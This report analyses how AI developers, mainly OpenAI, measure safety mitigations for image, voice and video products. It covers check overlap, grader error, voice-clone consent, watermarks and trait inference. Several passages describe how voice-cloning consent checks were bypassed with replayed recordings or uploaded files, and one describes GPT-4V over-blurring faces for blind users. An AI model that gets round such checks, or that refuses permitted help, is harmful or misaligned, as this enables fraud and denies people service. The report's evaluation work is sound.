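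Once people are using a model, its developer can directly measure how often it gives undesired responses. During A/B tests of GPT-5.1, in which some users got one version and some another, OpenAI estimated this rate for sensitive conversations. Undesired responses were so rare that the estimates were very uncertain. For example, if one conversation in 10,000 contains an undesired response and the test covers 50,000 conversations, the developer should expect 5 such responses but could see 1 or 10. The developer couldn't then tell whether a new version had halved the rate. OpenAI continues these measurements after launch, when it has far more conversations.

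Tests before release and measurements in real use can also give conflicting results about whether a model has improved. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly worse than its predecessor on prepared tests for unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT, but better in early live measurements, with high statistical confidence. The prepared conversations were typically very long and began with bad answers from past models, so they were closer to a worst case. Both results could be right if the new model handles ordinary conversations better and extreme ones worse. The developer would then still need to protect a small number of vulnerable users.

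### Two checks on the same images

Most products have several safeguards, and a developer needs to know how much each one adds. OpenAI published enough figures to calculate this for ChatGPT Images 2.0. It gave the generator prompts designed to produce prohibited images, and a grader judged that 685 of the 3,112 resulting images violated OpenAI's policies. OpenAI then measured separately whether the prompt check and the image check would have caught each of the 685.

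The image check caught 598 and the prompt check caught 529. Together they caught 658, which left 27. Adding 598 and 529 gives 1,127 and counts every image that both checks caught twice, so the overlap is 1,127 − 658 = 469. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Prompt check caught it | Prompt check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image check caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image check missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
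| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

If the two checks failed independently, the chance of both missing an image would be the product of their miss rates. The image check missed 87 of 685 images, or 12.7%, and the prompt check missed 156, or 22.8%. The product is 2.9%, or about 20 images. Both checks actually missed 27, about a third more.

The extra misses suggest that images that get past one check are somewhat more likely to get past the other. The prompt check caught 78% of the images that the image check caught but only 69% of those that the image check missed, so it was a little weaker where the product depended on it most. This is probably because some cases are hard for both checks, such as a mildly worded request that produces a borderline picture. If both checks apply the same written policy, a gap in the policy will also affect both.

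The gap is small, though. Even with independent failures, chance would produce 27 or more misses about 3 or 4% of the time. The prompt check was worth having, because the product would have shown 87 prohibited images if every image that got past the image check had also got past the prompt check. But a developer that estimated the combined miss rate by multiplying the separate ones would have underestimated it.

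For thinking mode, OpenAI ran the same prompts repeatedly because the first run produced too few violations to measure recall well. This gave 6,944 images, of which 464 violated policy. The image check missed 107 of these and the prompt check missed 242. If the checks failed independently, both would have missed about 56 of the same images. They both missed 58, so there was almost no sign that they tended to miss the same images. Repeating the prompts made the figures more precise but did not make the prompts more varied.

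The two modes reached nearly the same result in different ways:

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images that violated policy | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of those that the checks caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Prohibited images left, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Thinking mode's training turned many harmful requests into safe images, so the checks had fewer violations to catch. The remaining violations were probably harder to detect, as with the video generator's trained model. The middle row alone is therefore misleading, because it makes thinking mode look less safe.

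All the prompts in this test were meant to produce prohibited images, so the results are weak evidence about over-refusal. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 2,427 acceptable images in standard mode the checks would have blocked. Blocking all of them could not have lowered the combined recall.

Results from separate tests are also hard to compare. When OpenAI tested its next image generator in September 2026, it included Images 2.0 for comparison. For Images 2.0, 1.64% of the prompts led to a prohibited image that the checks would have let through, nearly twice the 0.87% from April. But OpenAI used a different set of prompts in September, and the grader or the safeguards may also have changed.

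It is fairer to test the old and new generators on the same prompts, as OpenAI did in September. OpenAI then applied McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which the two generators had different outcomes. Suppose the old generator fails on 12 prompts that the new one passes, and the new one fails on 5 that the old one passes. If they were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 14% of the time, so the developer couldn't claim an improvement. In OpenAI's test, both new generators let through slightly fewer prohibited images overall than Images 2.0, but neither difference was statistically significant.

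### Automated graders

Testing a mitigation requires judging whether each response is acceptable. Human graders are slow and expensive, and reading thousands of disturbing responses can harm them, so developers leave much of the grading to software. OpenAI used automated graders, human labels or both for GPT-4o. For its October 2025 tests of how ChatGPT handles people in distress, it used language models as graders.

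A grader's mistakes distort the measured failure rate most when failures are rare. Suppose a grader recognises 90% of unsafe responses but also wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. Before a mitigation, 200 of 1,000 responses are unsafe. The grader flags 180 of them and 16 safe ones, which gives a measured failure rate of 19.6%, close to the true 20%. After the mitigation, only 10 are unsafe. The grader flags 9 of them and about 20 safe ones, so the measured rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate of 1%, which makes the mitigation look less effective than it is.

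The team can correct for this if people check a sample of the grader's verdicts:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, a true failure rate of 1%. The correction depends on the accuracy of the estimates from the human sample. If the false alarm rate were actually 1.5% instead of 2%, the true failure rate would be 1.6%.

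For Images 2.0, OpenAI reduced the grader's random errors by using the consensus of ten judgements per image. If each judgement were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, at least six of the ten would be right more than 99.8% of the time. But repeating the judgement doesn't correct systematic errors, so a grader that mistakes every medical diagram for gore will probably do so in all ten judgements.

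Grading errors could also explain part of the gap between the 27 images that both checks missed and the 20 expected if their failures were independent. If the grader wrongly marked an acceptable image as a violation, both checks would be right to let it through, but the test would count it as a miss by both. Suppose this happened with 7 of the 27. Both checks would then have missed 20 real violations, and the number expected from independent failures would be between 17 and 18.

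The grader can also make the opposite mistake and pass images that are violations, which can make the safeguards look better than they are. The 685 violations include only those the grader recognised, so they leave out any image that the grader and both checks accepted by mistake. If there were 30 of these, the checks would have caught 658 of 715 violations, and recall would fall from 96.1% to 92.0%. The grader and the checks could miss the same images if the developer builds them from similar models or gives them the same policy. Having people review a random sample of the images that the grader passed would show how often this happens.

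OpenAI has also changed what counts as a failure for its image generators. It says it moved from "raw taxonomy-matching" to judging the real risk of a harmful output, and by September it was basing that judgment on how harm arises in actual use. A cartoon sword fight might have failed under the older approach because it matches the category of violence, but it would presumably pass under the new one because it hurts nobody. This keeps trivial cases out of the failure rate but makes grading harder. The Korean researchers who checked KSAFE-MM agreed much less often about whether an item was harmful than about its category. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors but gives no error rate.

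### Which categories have published scores

A developer can describe a mitigation without publishing any evidence that it works. For GPT-4o, OpenAI listed mitigations for copyrighted content and for erotic and violent speech but gave no score for either. It said it intended to track how well the copyright measures worked.

OpenAI's published results for GPT-Live have gaps in the risk categories most specific to voice. Its red teamers tested impersonation, speaker identification and inferences about sensitive traits, and the company reports that follow-up rounds confirmed its mitigations for the problems it had addressed. It published no failure rates from this work. OpenAI may well have measured these risks privately, but without published figures to compare with GPT-4o's 2024 scores for speaker identification and trait inference, outsiders can't tell whether the newer models do better or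 worse.

In the table below, "general" means the safety training and live checks that OpenAI describes for GPT-Live as a whole.

| Model | Category | Published mitigation | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Unauthorized voice generation | Yes | Yes, for the voice classifier |
| GPT-4o | Speaker identification | Yes | Yes, for refusals and correct answers |
| GPT-4o | Copyrighted content | Yes | **No** |
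| GPT-4o | Ungrounded inference and sensitive trait attribution | Yes | Yes, one figure for both |
| GPT-4o | Disallowed content in audio | Yes | Yes, for unsafe answers and over-refusals |
| GPT-4o | Erotic and violent speech | Yes | **No** |
| GPT-4o | Worse service for some accents | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-Live | Sexual content, illicit behaviour, mental health, personal data, emotional reliance, self-harm | General | Yes, on real and synthetic prompts |
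| GPT-Live | Hate, gore | General | Yes, on synthetic prompts only |
| GPT-Live | Voice cloning and impersonation | General; the model followed the policy by default | **No** |
| GPT-Live | Speaker identification | General | **No** |
| GPT-Live | Sensitive trait inference | General | **No** |
| GPT-Live | Childlike voices, scams and manipulation, audio perturbations | General | **No** |

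## Imitating real people's voices and likenesses

A model that can speak in a real person's voice can harm both the people who hear it and the person it imitates. The most familiar harm is fraud. Arshad (2026), in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*, reports a marketing professor's explanation that scam calls using cloned voices work because a familiar voice lowers people's defences. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, according to government data in the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). That total covers impostors of every kind, so it doesn't show how much voice cloning adds to the losses.

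A copied voice can also spread false statements. Before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, a robocall in a fake Joe Biden voice told people not to vote. A voice can be misused without deceiving anyone, too. An actor loses work when a company narrates an advert in their cloned voice, even if the company discloses the cloning. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) describes a campaign against unauthorized generative AI that 26 Japanese voice actors launched in 2024.

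All these cases involve deliberate copying, but GPT-4o imitated its own users' voices by accident. Other models have milder faults of this type, such as speaker drift, which *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (2026) defines as a gradual change in who seems to be talking within a single utterance. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), which presents an open voice model, reports drift over longer conversations when the model copies a voice that wasn't in its training data. Similarity to the target voice fell from 0.757 to 0.685, where 1 is a perfect match.

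A taxonomy entry has to cover both deliberate and accidental copying, which need different rules. For deliberate copying, a developer might forbid speech in any identifiable person's voice without permission, whatever the words. The assistant could still read out a politician's speech in its own voice or talk like a pirate. A comedian's request for an impression of the prime minister is a harder case. The assistant could decline the impression and offer to read the script in its usual voice. Accidental copying involves no request to decline, so the model has to stay in its approved voice, and a safeguard has to stop it when it doesn't.

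### How a program compares two voices

OpenAI created GPT-4o's preset voices with voice actors, trained the model to reply in the chosen one, and ran a live classifier to cut off any other voice. It doesn't explain how the classifier works internally. The usual method starts with a neural network that turns a few seconds of speech into a list of numbers called a speaker embedding, which works as a fingerprint of the voice. Two recordings of the same person should produce similar lists, even if the words differ. *ReDimNet2+* (2026), on a system for verifying speakers, compares the lists by cosine similarity:

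similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b multiplies them number by number and adds the results, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as arrows in space. Real embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the preset voice is (3, 4) and the new speech is (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If the new speech is (5, 0), the similarity is 15/25, or 0.60. With a threshold of 0.80, the program would accept the speech at (4, 3) and cut off the speech at (5, 0).

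Raising the threshold catches more unapproved voices but also cuts off more speech in the approved voice. Researchers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the two mistakes are equally common. According to Kato, newer systems have rates below 1% on VoxCeleb, a standard set of recordings.

Acting makes it much harder to tell whether two clips have the same speaker. Kato cites a test with ten voice actors who performed five character styles. The equal error rate was 2.6% when both clips used the same style and 25.1% when the styles differed. A voice assistant that plays a dragon in a bedtime story could therefore be flagged by its own detector even if it isn't copying anyone.

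The choice of reference recording also affects what a voice check can detect. *SpeechDialogueFactory* (2025), a tool for producing artificial conversations, compares each utterance with the same speaker's previous one and flags any similarity below 0.9. This would catch a sudden change but could miss a gradual one. If the voice's embedding rotated 18 degrees in the same direction at every turn, each comparison would give a cosine similarity of about 0.95, but after five turns the similarity to the original voice would be 0. OpenAI avoids this problem by comparing the output with the preset voice every time.

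Checking speech as it is generated adds a time limit. The verification tests in *ReDimNet2+* use four-second clips, and the "No!" that GPT-4o said in a tester's voice was much shorter. A live check has to either decide from less audio or let more of the wrong voice through before acting.

### What GPT-4o's voice check achieved

OpenAI tested the classifier on other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and an assortment of human recordings. It published these results:

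| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

On this basis, OpenAI says the system catches 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice and calls the remaining risk minimal. But it doesn't define "meaningful" or give the number of test cases, so the true recall could be somewhat lower. Some cases may also have been easy, since two preset voices presumably sound quite different. Imitation would be hardest to detect if the user sounded like the preset voice, although the user might not notice it then either.

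There could be many needless cut-offs despite the reassuring precision figure. OpenAI doesn't say what share of its test cases were deviations, so the following hypothetical example assumes that half were. It also assumes that one in 1,000 real conversations contains a deviation.

| | Test set | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Deviations, all caught | 1,000 | 100 |
| Conversations in the right voice | 1,000 | 99,900 |
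| Of these, needlessly cut off (about 4.2%) | 42 | about 4,160 |
| Share of cut-offs that were justified | 96% | about 2% |

The result depends heavily on the assumed share of deviations in the test set. If only a tenth of the test cases were deviations, the same precision would imply a false alarm rate of about 0.5%, and about 18% of cut-offs in real use would be justified. Under either assumption, most cut-offs would happen while the model was using the right voice.

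OpenAI acknowledges that the check may disconnect more conversations than necessary, particularly when they aren't in English, and treats this as a quality and usability problem. In the half-and-half example, a precision of 0.95 implies a false alarm rate of 5.3%, about a quarter higher than for English. Setting the threshold to favour recall is still reasonable, because a user can restart a dropped call but can't undo a fraud. However, the burden is uneven if Hindi speakers have to restart calls more often than English speakers.

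OpenAI kept to predefined voices for GPT-Live in ChatGPT and says it has safeguards against imitating real people.

### Music and copyrighted audio

A check on the model's voice cannot stop it from singing an entire copyrighted song in its approved voice. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for copyrighted content, including audio, and added separate filters.

A text filter adapted to audio conversations can recognise lyrics, whether the model sings or recites them, but not a hummed tune. The music filter can catch the humming, but as OpenAI describes it, this filter blocks outputs containing music, with no exception for songs that are out of copyright. It could therefore stop the model from singing a centuries-old lullaby or demonstrating a scale to a music student.

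Singing was banned in the limited first release of Advanced Voice Mode, so these filters did not have to classify difficult cases, such as a parody that sets new words to a protected tune.

### Consent for custom voices

A fixed set of voices suits ChatGPT, but a company may want its telephone assistant to have its own voice. OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to outside developers on September 10, 2026. Developers had to ask OpenAI's sales team for access to custom voices, according to the company's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

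An eligible OpenAI customer must supply two recordings to copy a voice. In the first, the voice actor reads a fixed statement of ownership and consent, which OpenAI provides in 16 languages. The upload fails if the actor departs from the script. The second is a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to imitate, and OpenAI rejects it if the speaker doesn't match the one who gave consent. An organisation can make at most 20 voices this way. Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project* describes a similar comparison between a spoken consent statement and the training recordings.

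The fixed wording makes voice theft harder, because a fraudster can find plenty of clips of a celebrity online but probably none of her reading the statement. It also excludes some people with a good reason to clone a voice. A man who has lost his speech to illness may have hours of old recordings but be unable to read the statement aloud.

OpenAI also lets any customer of its developer service create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent. It requires no consent recording because there is no source speaker. It prohibits requests for a child's voice or an imitation of a named person, public figure or fictional character. A description that names nobody could still produce a voice similar to a real person's, whether by accident or on purpose, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the voices are unique.

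### Outside tests of voice cloning

Companies that sell voice cloning have often relied on much weaker checks. In 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six products lacked basic steps against unauthorized cloning. NBC Miami reported the details:

| Safeguard | Products | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| Ticking a box to say the speaker has agreed | ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | The user's word was the only protection. |
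| Recording live instead of uploading a file | Resemble AI | Playing a recording from a computer was enough to get past it. |
| Recording a specific consent statement | Descript | It was somewhat effective, and hard to fake without a clone from another service. |

ElevenLabs also blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to a company response reported by Biometric Update. It introduced this policy after the Biden robocall, and 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* found that users could still clone Biden's voice. That test is now old, but blocking a list of voices is inherently difficult because the system has to search for a match among many people instead of comparing speech with one known voice.

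Kato measured the error rates of such a search with 1,168 Japanese voice actors. With a general-purpose English embedding model, the search wrongly matched about half the clones of people outside the group to an actor in it, and at the same threshold it missed 32% of the clones that one tool had made of actors in the group. An embedding model trained on Japanese voice actors cut the false matches to between 1.5% and 10%. Trained voices are unusually similar to one another, so a list of politicians might be easier to protect. Even then, a threshold that misses fewer clones will block more innocent customers.

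ElevenLabs' *Safety*, the company's current account of its safeguards, also lists customer vetting, human reviewers and bans. The company requires technological verification for Professional Voice Cloning and acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes block honest users or miss malicious ones. *Alania-2* (2026), on a Turkish speech generator, describes a similar division, in which professional clones need a live reading and a voice match, while instant clones need only the user's statement that the speaker agreed. The weaker check therefore applies to the product that suits a scammer better, since a quick copy may be good enough for a short call on a bad line.

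A safeguard can also be weaker than it looks. When the Consumer Federation of America tested Speechify for its July 2026 complaint, the product asked users to read a script aloud but didn't check that the recording contained those words. Users could also upload a file instead of recording. The testers cloned the voices of a private individual and a public figure, and the product generated audio for every scam script they tried, including one in which a grandchild begs for bail money. The complaint is advocacy for regulatory action, so it presents one side, but its tests are specific enough for a regulator to repeat.

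None of these checks binds someone who runs a model at home. *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (2026) presents an open-source conversation model that copies a voice from a few seconds of audio. Its makers offer this ability as a feature, though OpenAI treated it as a fault. A company's consent rules can therefore limit how much its own product adds to the problem, but they can't stop people from cloning voices with other models.

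### Sora 2's consent system for likenesses

Video models can imitate a person's face as well as their voice. On September 30, 2025, OpenAI launched Sora 2, which generated video with matching sound, together with a social app. Users could record a short video of themselves, called a cameo, and let other people generate clips with their likeness.

According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the system was meant at launch to block depictions of real people unless they had opted in through a cameo. It didn't support transforming existing videos or generating public figures from text, and it restricted uploads of photographs showing realistic people. That upload restriction should have stopped the man with a photograph of a stranger on a train before anyone had to judge his script.

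Someone who agrees to appear in a video hasn't agreed to everything it might show. A woman could share her cameo with a friend for a birthday greeting, and he could instead make a video of her recommending a fraudulent investment. OpenAI gave users controls over their likeness and ran extra classifiers on clips of real people to detect nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud.

The published tests cover only part of this. For sexual content that used a real person's likeness, the safeguards blocked 98.4% of unsafe outputs and allowed 97.6% of harmless ones. OpenAI gave no score for how well the consent system kept people who hadn't opted in from appearing at all. A harmless-looking clip of someone who hadn't opted in saying "happy birthday" would violate the consent rule, but it wouldn't count as a failure in any published category.

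Ubergizmo (2026) reported that deepfakes of celebrities, political leaders and historical figures appeared in the app soon after launch, despite the rules. OpenAI temporarily blocked videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after users made what it called "disrespectful depictions", according to CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*. His case exposes a gap in an opt-in system, since the dead can't record a cameo and the system card doesn't say who may decide for them. Videos of popular characters drew copyright complaints. OpenAI renamed cameos "characters" after legal challenges.

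OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026, that it would discontinue Sora, and closed the consumer website and app on April 26. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives September 24 as the closing date for the developer version. The company attributed the decision to its need for computing power and a narrower focus, as Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) also reported, so the closure is not evidence that the consent system failed.

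### Watermarks and provenance data

If a fake gets past the other safeguards, a mark in the file may still show where it came from. Sora 2 put a visible moving watermark on downloaded videos. It also attached C2PA metadata, the signed record of origin that OpenAI uses for images.

Audio can't carry a visible label. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company has added SynthID, a watermark it also uses for images, to supported audio from ChatGPT and its developer service since July 31, 2026. OpenAI's public tool can check an uploaded file for the watermark.

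OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the guide to the developer version of this checker, describes several limits:

- For audio, it looks only for SynthID, while images get a C2PA check as well.
- Each clip can last no more than 60 seconds.
- A positive result doesn't identify the person who made the recording.
- A negative result doesn't show that a recording is real. The watermark may have degraded, or the clip may come from an older OpenAI model or another company's.

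The last limit is the most serious in a dispute. If someone fakes a confession in a mayor's voice with an open model that adds no watermark, a journalist who checks the clip for a watermark will get a negative result, and the mayor's opponents could wrongly present that result as proof that the confession is genuine. ElevenLabs's classifier detects only audio from ElevenLabs, so the journalist would have to try one company's tool after another and might still find nothing.

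Checking audio for a watermark is more useful when it finds one. A bank investigating a suspicious voicemail could learn that OpenAI's tools had processed the audio and report it to the company. But a parent on a live call from a supposed kidnapper can't run this check because there is no file to upload. Arshad's article recommends a simpler defence, a safe word that the family agrees on in advance.

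## Identifying people and inferring their traits

A model that takes in speech or images may harm people by naming someone who wanted to stay anonymous, or by guessing at a stranger's religion or health. OpenAI divides these risks into identification, ungrounded inference and sensitive trait attribution. It first wrote rules on them for images, almost a year before it published the GPT-4o system card.

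### GPT-4V's refusals and blind users' objections

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) lists three kinds of request about people in pictures that GPT-4V should refuse:

- **Identity:** who someone is, or whether two photographs show the same person.
- **Sensitive traits:** for example, a person's age or race.
- **Ungrounded inferences:** conclusions that neither the picture nor the text supports, such as "who is more dangerous?" or "what job does she have?"

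Red teamers found that early versions tended to stereotype people. When one tester asked for advice for a woman in a picture, the model focused on her weight.

After training, GPT-4V refused more than 98% of identification requests and 100% of requests for ungrounded inferences in OpenAI's own tests. The identification test used pictures of celebrities, members of Congress and employees, who were included to represent less public people. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, GPT-4 could recognise prominent people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not people who rarely appear in pictures online. The refusals therefore added little protection for the most obscure people. Specialised face-search services such as Clearview AI and PimEyes could identify far more people than GPT-4 could.

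The refusals also made the system less useful to blind people. Be My Eyes, which makes an app for people with impaired vision, had been testing GPT-4V since March 2023. By September, 16,000 blind and low-vision testers were requesting 25,000 picture descriptions a day. Because of privacy concerns, the system sometimes blurred faces or left them out of its descriptions. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes objected that users could no longer easily check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. The company stressed that it was asking for descriptions of faces, not names. David Redmond, a blind user, wrote that the app had started to block every image containing a face. He accepted that the privacy concerns had some basis, because the app had once told him someone's name unprompted.

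OpenAI responded by designing safeguards that would let the Be My Eyes app describe faces without naming anyone. A user could then find out whether she is smiling in a photograph, but not which of her friends has just walked in. OpenAI hoped to find a way to allow that too. One possibility would be to recognise only friends who have agreed to it and whose pictures the user has stored. The card also left open whether a model should identify public figures such as Alan Turing, and whether blind users should have special rules.

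### GPT-4o's rules for voices

For GPT-4o's voice, OpenAI still required the model to refuse requests for identification and ungrounded inference but relaxed the rule on sensitive traits. GPT-4V was supposed to refuse most questions about such traits, while GPT-4o is supposed to give hedged answers.

| Recording | Question | Wanted response |
|---|---|---|
| A celebrity orders a coffee | Who is this? | Refuse |
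| A stranger recites "four score and seven years ago" | Who said this? | Name Abraham Lincoln |
| A caller says "this is Dana from accounts" | Who is calling? | Name Dana |
| A stranger explains a train timetable | How intelligent is she? | Refuse |
| The same stranger | What accent does she have? | Say that she sounds as if she has a British accent |

In the second and third cases, the model can answer from the words alone. In the third, however, a fraudster could also claim to be Dana, so a better answer would be that the caller gives her name as Dana.

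OpenAI calls an inference ungrounded if audio alone can't support it. Its examples are inferences about race, occupation and socioeconomic status, religious beliefs, personality, political attributes, intelligence, appearance, gender identity, sexual preference and criminal history. A wrong guess could lead to someone losing a job or reinforce a stereotype. OpenAI's examples of sensitive traits are accent and nationality, where it worries about surveillance and worse service for people with certain voices.

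Neither list mentions age, health or emotion, although all three can affect how a person sounds. A voice assistant may need to respond to them, for example when a caller is crying or a child is speaking. The lists are only examples, but a team using them as its taxonomy would have to decide how to classify these three traits.

When asked to identify a speaker, the released GPT-4o refused 98% of the requests it should have refused. It mishandled about one in six of the requests it was permitted to answer. It seems that most of these errors were refusals to name the source of a famous quotation.

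These scores don't show whether the model would have named the right person when it failed to refuse. OpenAI measured accuracy separately for GPT-4V and reported reducing it to 0%. Accuracy matters because a wrong name can also do harm. A manager who plays a whistleblower's call to a model and gets an innocent employee's name may punish that employee.

For questions about traits, GPT-4o's single score for both categories rose from 60% to 84%. OpenAI doesn't give the mix of questions. With 100 questions, any of these invented results would produce the same 84%:

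| Ungrounded questions correctly refused | Sensitive questions correctly hedged | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 49 of 50 (98%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 84% |
| 35 of 50 (70%) | 49 of 50 (98%) | 84% |
| 4 of 20 (20%) | 80 of 80 (100%) | 84% |

In the first row, the model is reliable on the more harmful questions but sometimes refuses to discuss an accent or identifies one too confidently. In the third, it speculates about people's intelligence or religion four times out of five. The improvement could also come from only one category. If the early model had correctly refused 4 of 20 ungrounded questions and hedged 56 of 80 sensitive ones, it would have scored 60%, and the score could have risen to 84% without any improvement on ungrounded questions. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing a separate score for each category, but it published none for GPT-Live.

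Refusal rates also vary between developers. *MultiPriv (2025)* tests whether models that read images will extract private information, including by linking data back to a particular person (re-identification). GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused at high rates, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at intermediate rates, and several open models hardly ever refused.

Some products have to tell people apart by voice, so a high refusal rate isn't always desirable. Suppose a man asks the kitchen speaker to remind him about his wife's surprise party, and she later asks what is in the diary. To keep the secret, the device has to detect that a different person is asking. *VoxPrivacy (2026)*, a benchmark for this kind of privacy, points out that a speech model has to infer whom it is talking to from the sound of the voice. A developer could let the model match voices within a household that has agreed to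 it, but still have it refuse to name strangers.

### What models can infer from a voice

OpenAI's two categories rest on an assumption about which traits audio can reveal. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *HearSay Benchmark* by asking 13 audio models to infer eight traits from more than 22,000 clips. Most clips came from public lectures, and the team took labels such as education from speakers' biographies and public records. The prompt told each model to act as a "Forensic Vocal Profiler" and to ignore the words. The OpenAI model in the table is the audio version of GPT-4o mini, which is smaller than GPT-4o.

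| Trait | Average accuracy of nine open models | Best accuracy of any model | Refusals by OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 93% | 96% | 63% |
| Health | 43% | 50% | 20% |
| Age | 31% | 50% | 26% |
| Social stratum | 27% | 47% | 49% |
| Accent | 26% | 54% | 54% |
| Income | 26% | 61% | 94% |
| Weight | 25% | 44% | 100% |
| Education | 15% | 58% | 65% |

Accuracy isn't directly comparable between rows because random guessing would score 50% between two genders but 14% among seven accent groups. Refusals count as wrong answers.

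Even so, the results don't match OpenAI's boundary very well. Accent is OpenAI's standard example of a trait audio can reveal, but the best model got it right only 54% of the time. Income would count as ungrounded, yet one model got it right 61% of the time. OpenAI's small model also refused questions about accent slightly more often than questions about social stratum, which is roughly the reverse of the policy for GPT-4o.

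Some of these scores are weaker evidence than they look:

- **Income:** MERaLION, one of the open models, had the second-highest accuracy at 52%. But when Wang and colleagues gave it empty audio, its pattern of answers was almost the same. A model that always gives a common answer can score well without using the recording at all.
- **Health:** The clips for this trait contained coughs, sighs, laughter and throat clearing. Recognising a cough is much easier than detecting an illness from ordinary speech.
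- **Education:** Lecturers with different backgrounds may speak at different events, so a model might pick up the style of the talk or the sound of the room.
- **Gender:** The models were usually right, but a voice shows pitch and resonance, not how a person identifies. A woman with a deep voice could get the wrong answer every time.

The team also gave models transcripts instead of audio, and accuracy fell below random guessing. This suggests that the words alone didn't reveal the answers. But a model with no information should do about as well as chance, so many of the failures may have been refusals or unusable answers.

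A short instruction to avoid speculating about sensitive traits raised the average refusal rate across six models from 28% to almost 100% for income and from 0.1% to 14% for accent. For gender, the rate stayed below 1%. A developer could therefore prevent many guesses about income without retraining, but would need a stronger measure for gender.

Combining models can make trait inference more accurate. In *The Man Behind the Sound*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 12 traits, including personality, occupation and marital status. They found that audio models pick up useful details but reason poorly and make up details in long answers. In their system, a text model asks the audio model questions that need only short replies, then infers the trait from them. It beat audio models working alone by 9.8% to 40.7%. A team whose product pairs two models, as GPT-Live does, should test them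 together, because the voice model could refuse to infer a trait but still pass on a description that lets the other model infer it.

The same study shows how hard it is to test some traits. The researchers found no recordings labelled by personality for their preliminary tests, so they used emotional speech from 24 people. Sounding angry in one recording is poor evidence of a bad temper.

### Unequal performance across voices

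A model that refuses to state a person's trait can still be influenced by it. A voice assistant could decline to say where a caller comes from and still give her worse answers because it misunderstands her accent. To reduce this risk, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a varied set of voices.

OpenAI's accent test used 27 English voices and covered four tasks: general knowledge, exam questions, choosing a sensible continuation of a text, and predicting a passage's last word. GPT-4o did marginally but not significantly worse on all four tasks with these voices than with three of OpenAI's preset voices.

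The result is more reassuring about the average speaker than about any particular one. If GPT-4o scored 20 percentage points lower for one of the 27 voices and equally well for the others, the average would drop by only 0.7 points. All four differences were also in the same direction. If the voices made no difference and the tasks were independent, this would happen by chance one time in eight. The tasks weren't fully independent because they used the same voices, but a small real difference remains possible. A developer should report the lowest score for any voice as well as the average, and include real recordings in case the speech generator softens accents.

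### Finding where a photograph was taken

A photograph can also reveal where a person lives. In a 2023 assessment that is now out of date, OpenAI reported that GPT-4V could usually identify a photograph's location no more precisely than the city, so someone was less likely to find a person's exact location with the model alone.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, collected 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world and removed famous landmarks and direct clues to the location. Their method has a model list the visual clues first, then narrow the location down from region to street. These are the shares of photographs it placed within each distance:

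| Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Cost per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.7% | 58.5% | $0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.0% | 48.4% | $0.12 |

Broad features such as vegetation mostly helped identify the region, while small local details helped identify the street. A stalker with ten photographs taken near his ex-partner's new home may need only one of them to contain such a detail. If each photograph had an independent 25.7% chance of leading him to within a kilometre, at least one would do so 95% of the time, for less than $2. The real chance would be lower because photographs of the same street share many clues. He would also still have to work out which answer was right.

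Older comparisons made general-purpose models look less dangerous than specialised location tools. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that these tools often did well because they had other pictures by the same photographer. In one set of street photographs, 98% of the test images came from photographers who also appeared in the tools' training or search data. When the team removed this overlap, the leading tool, PLONK, named the correct country 47% of the time, down from 74%. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 66% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 58%, because they didn't use that data. On a set of Flickr photographs, Gemini got within a kilometre 24% of the time and GPT 17%.

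General chatbots may pose a greater risk than specialised tools to private people, whose photographs are less likely to be in those tools' databases. However, most of the photographs in both studies came from public collections, and the chatbots may have been trained on some of them.

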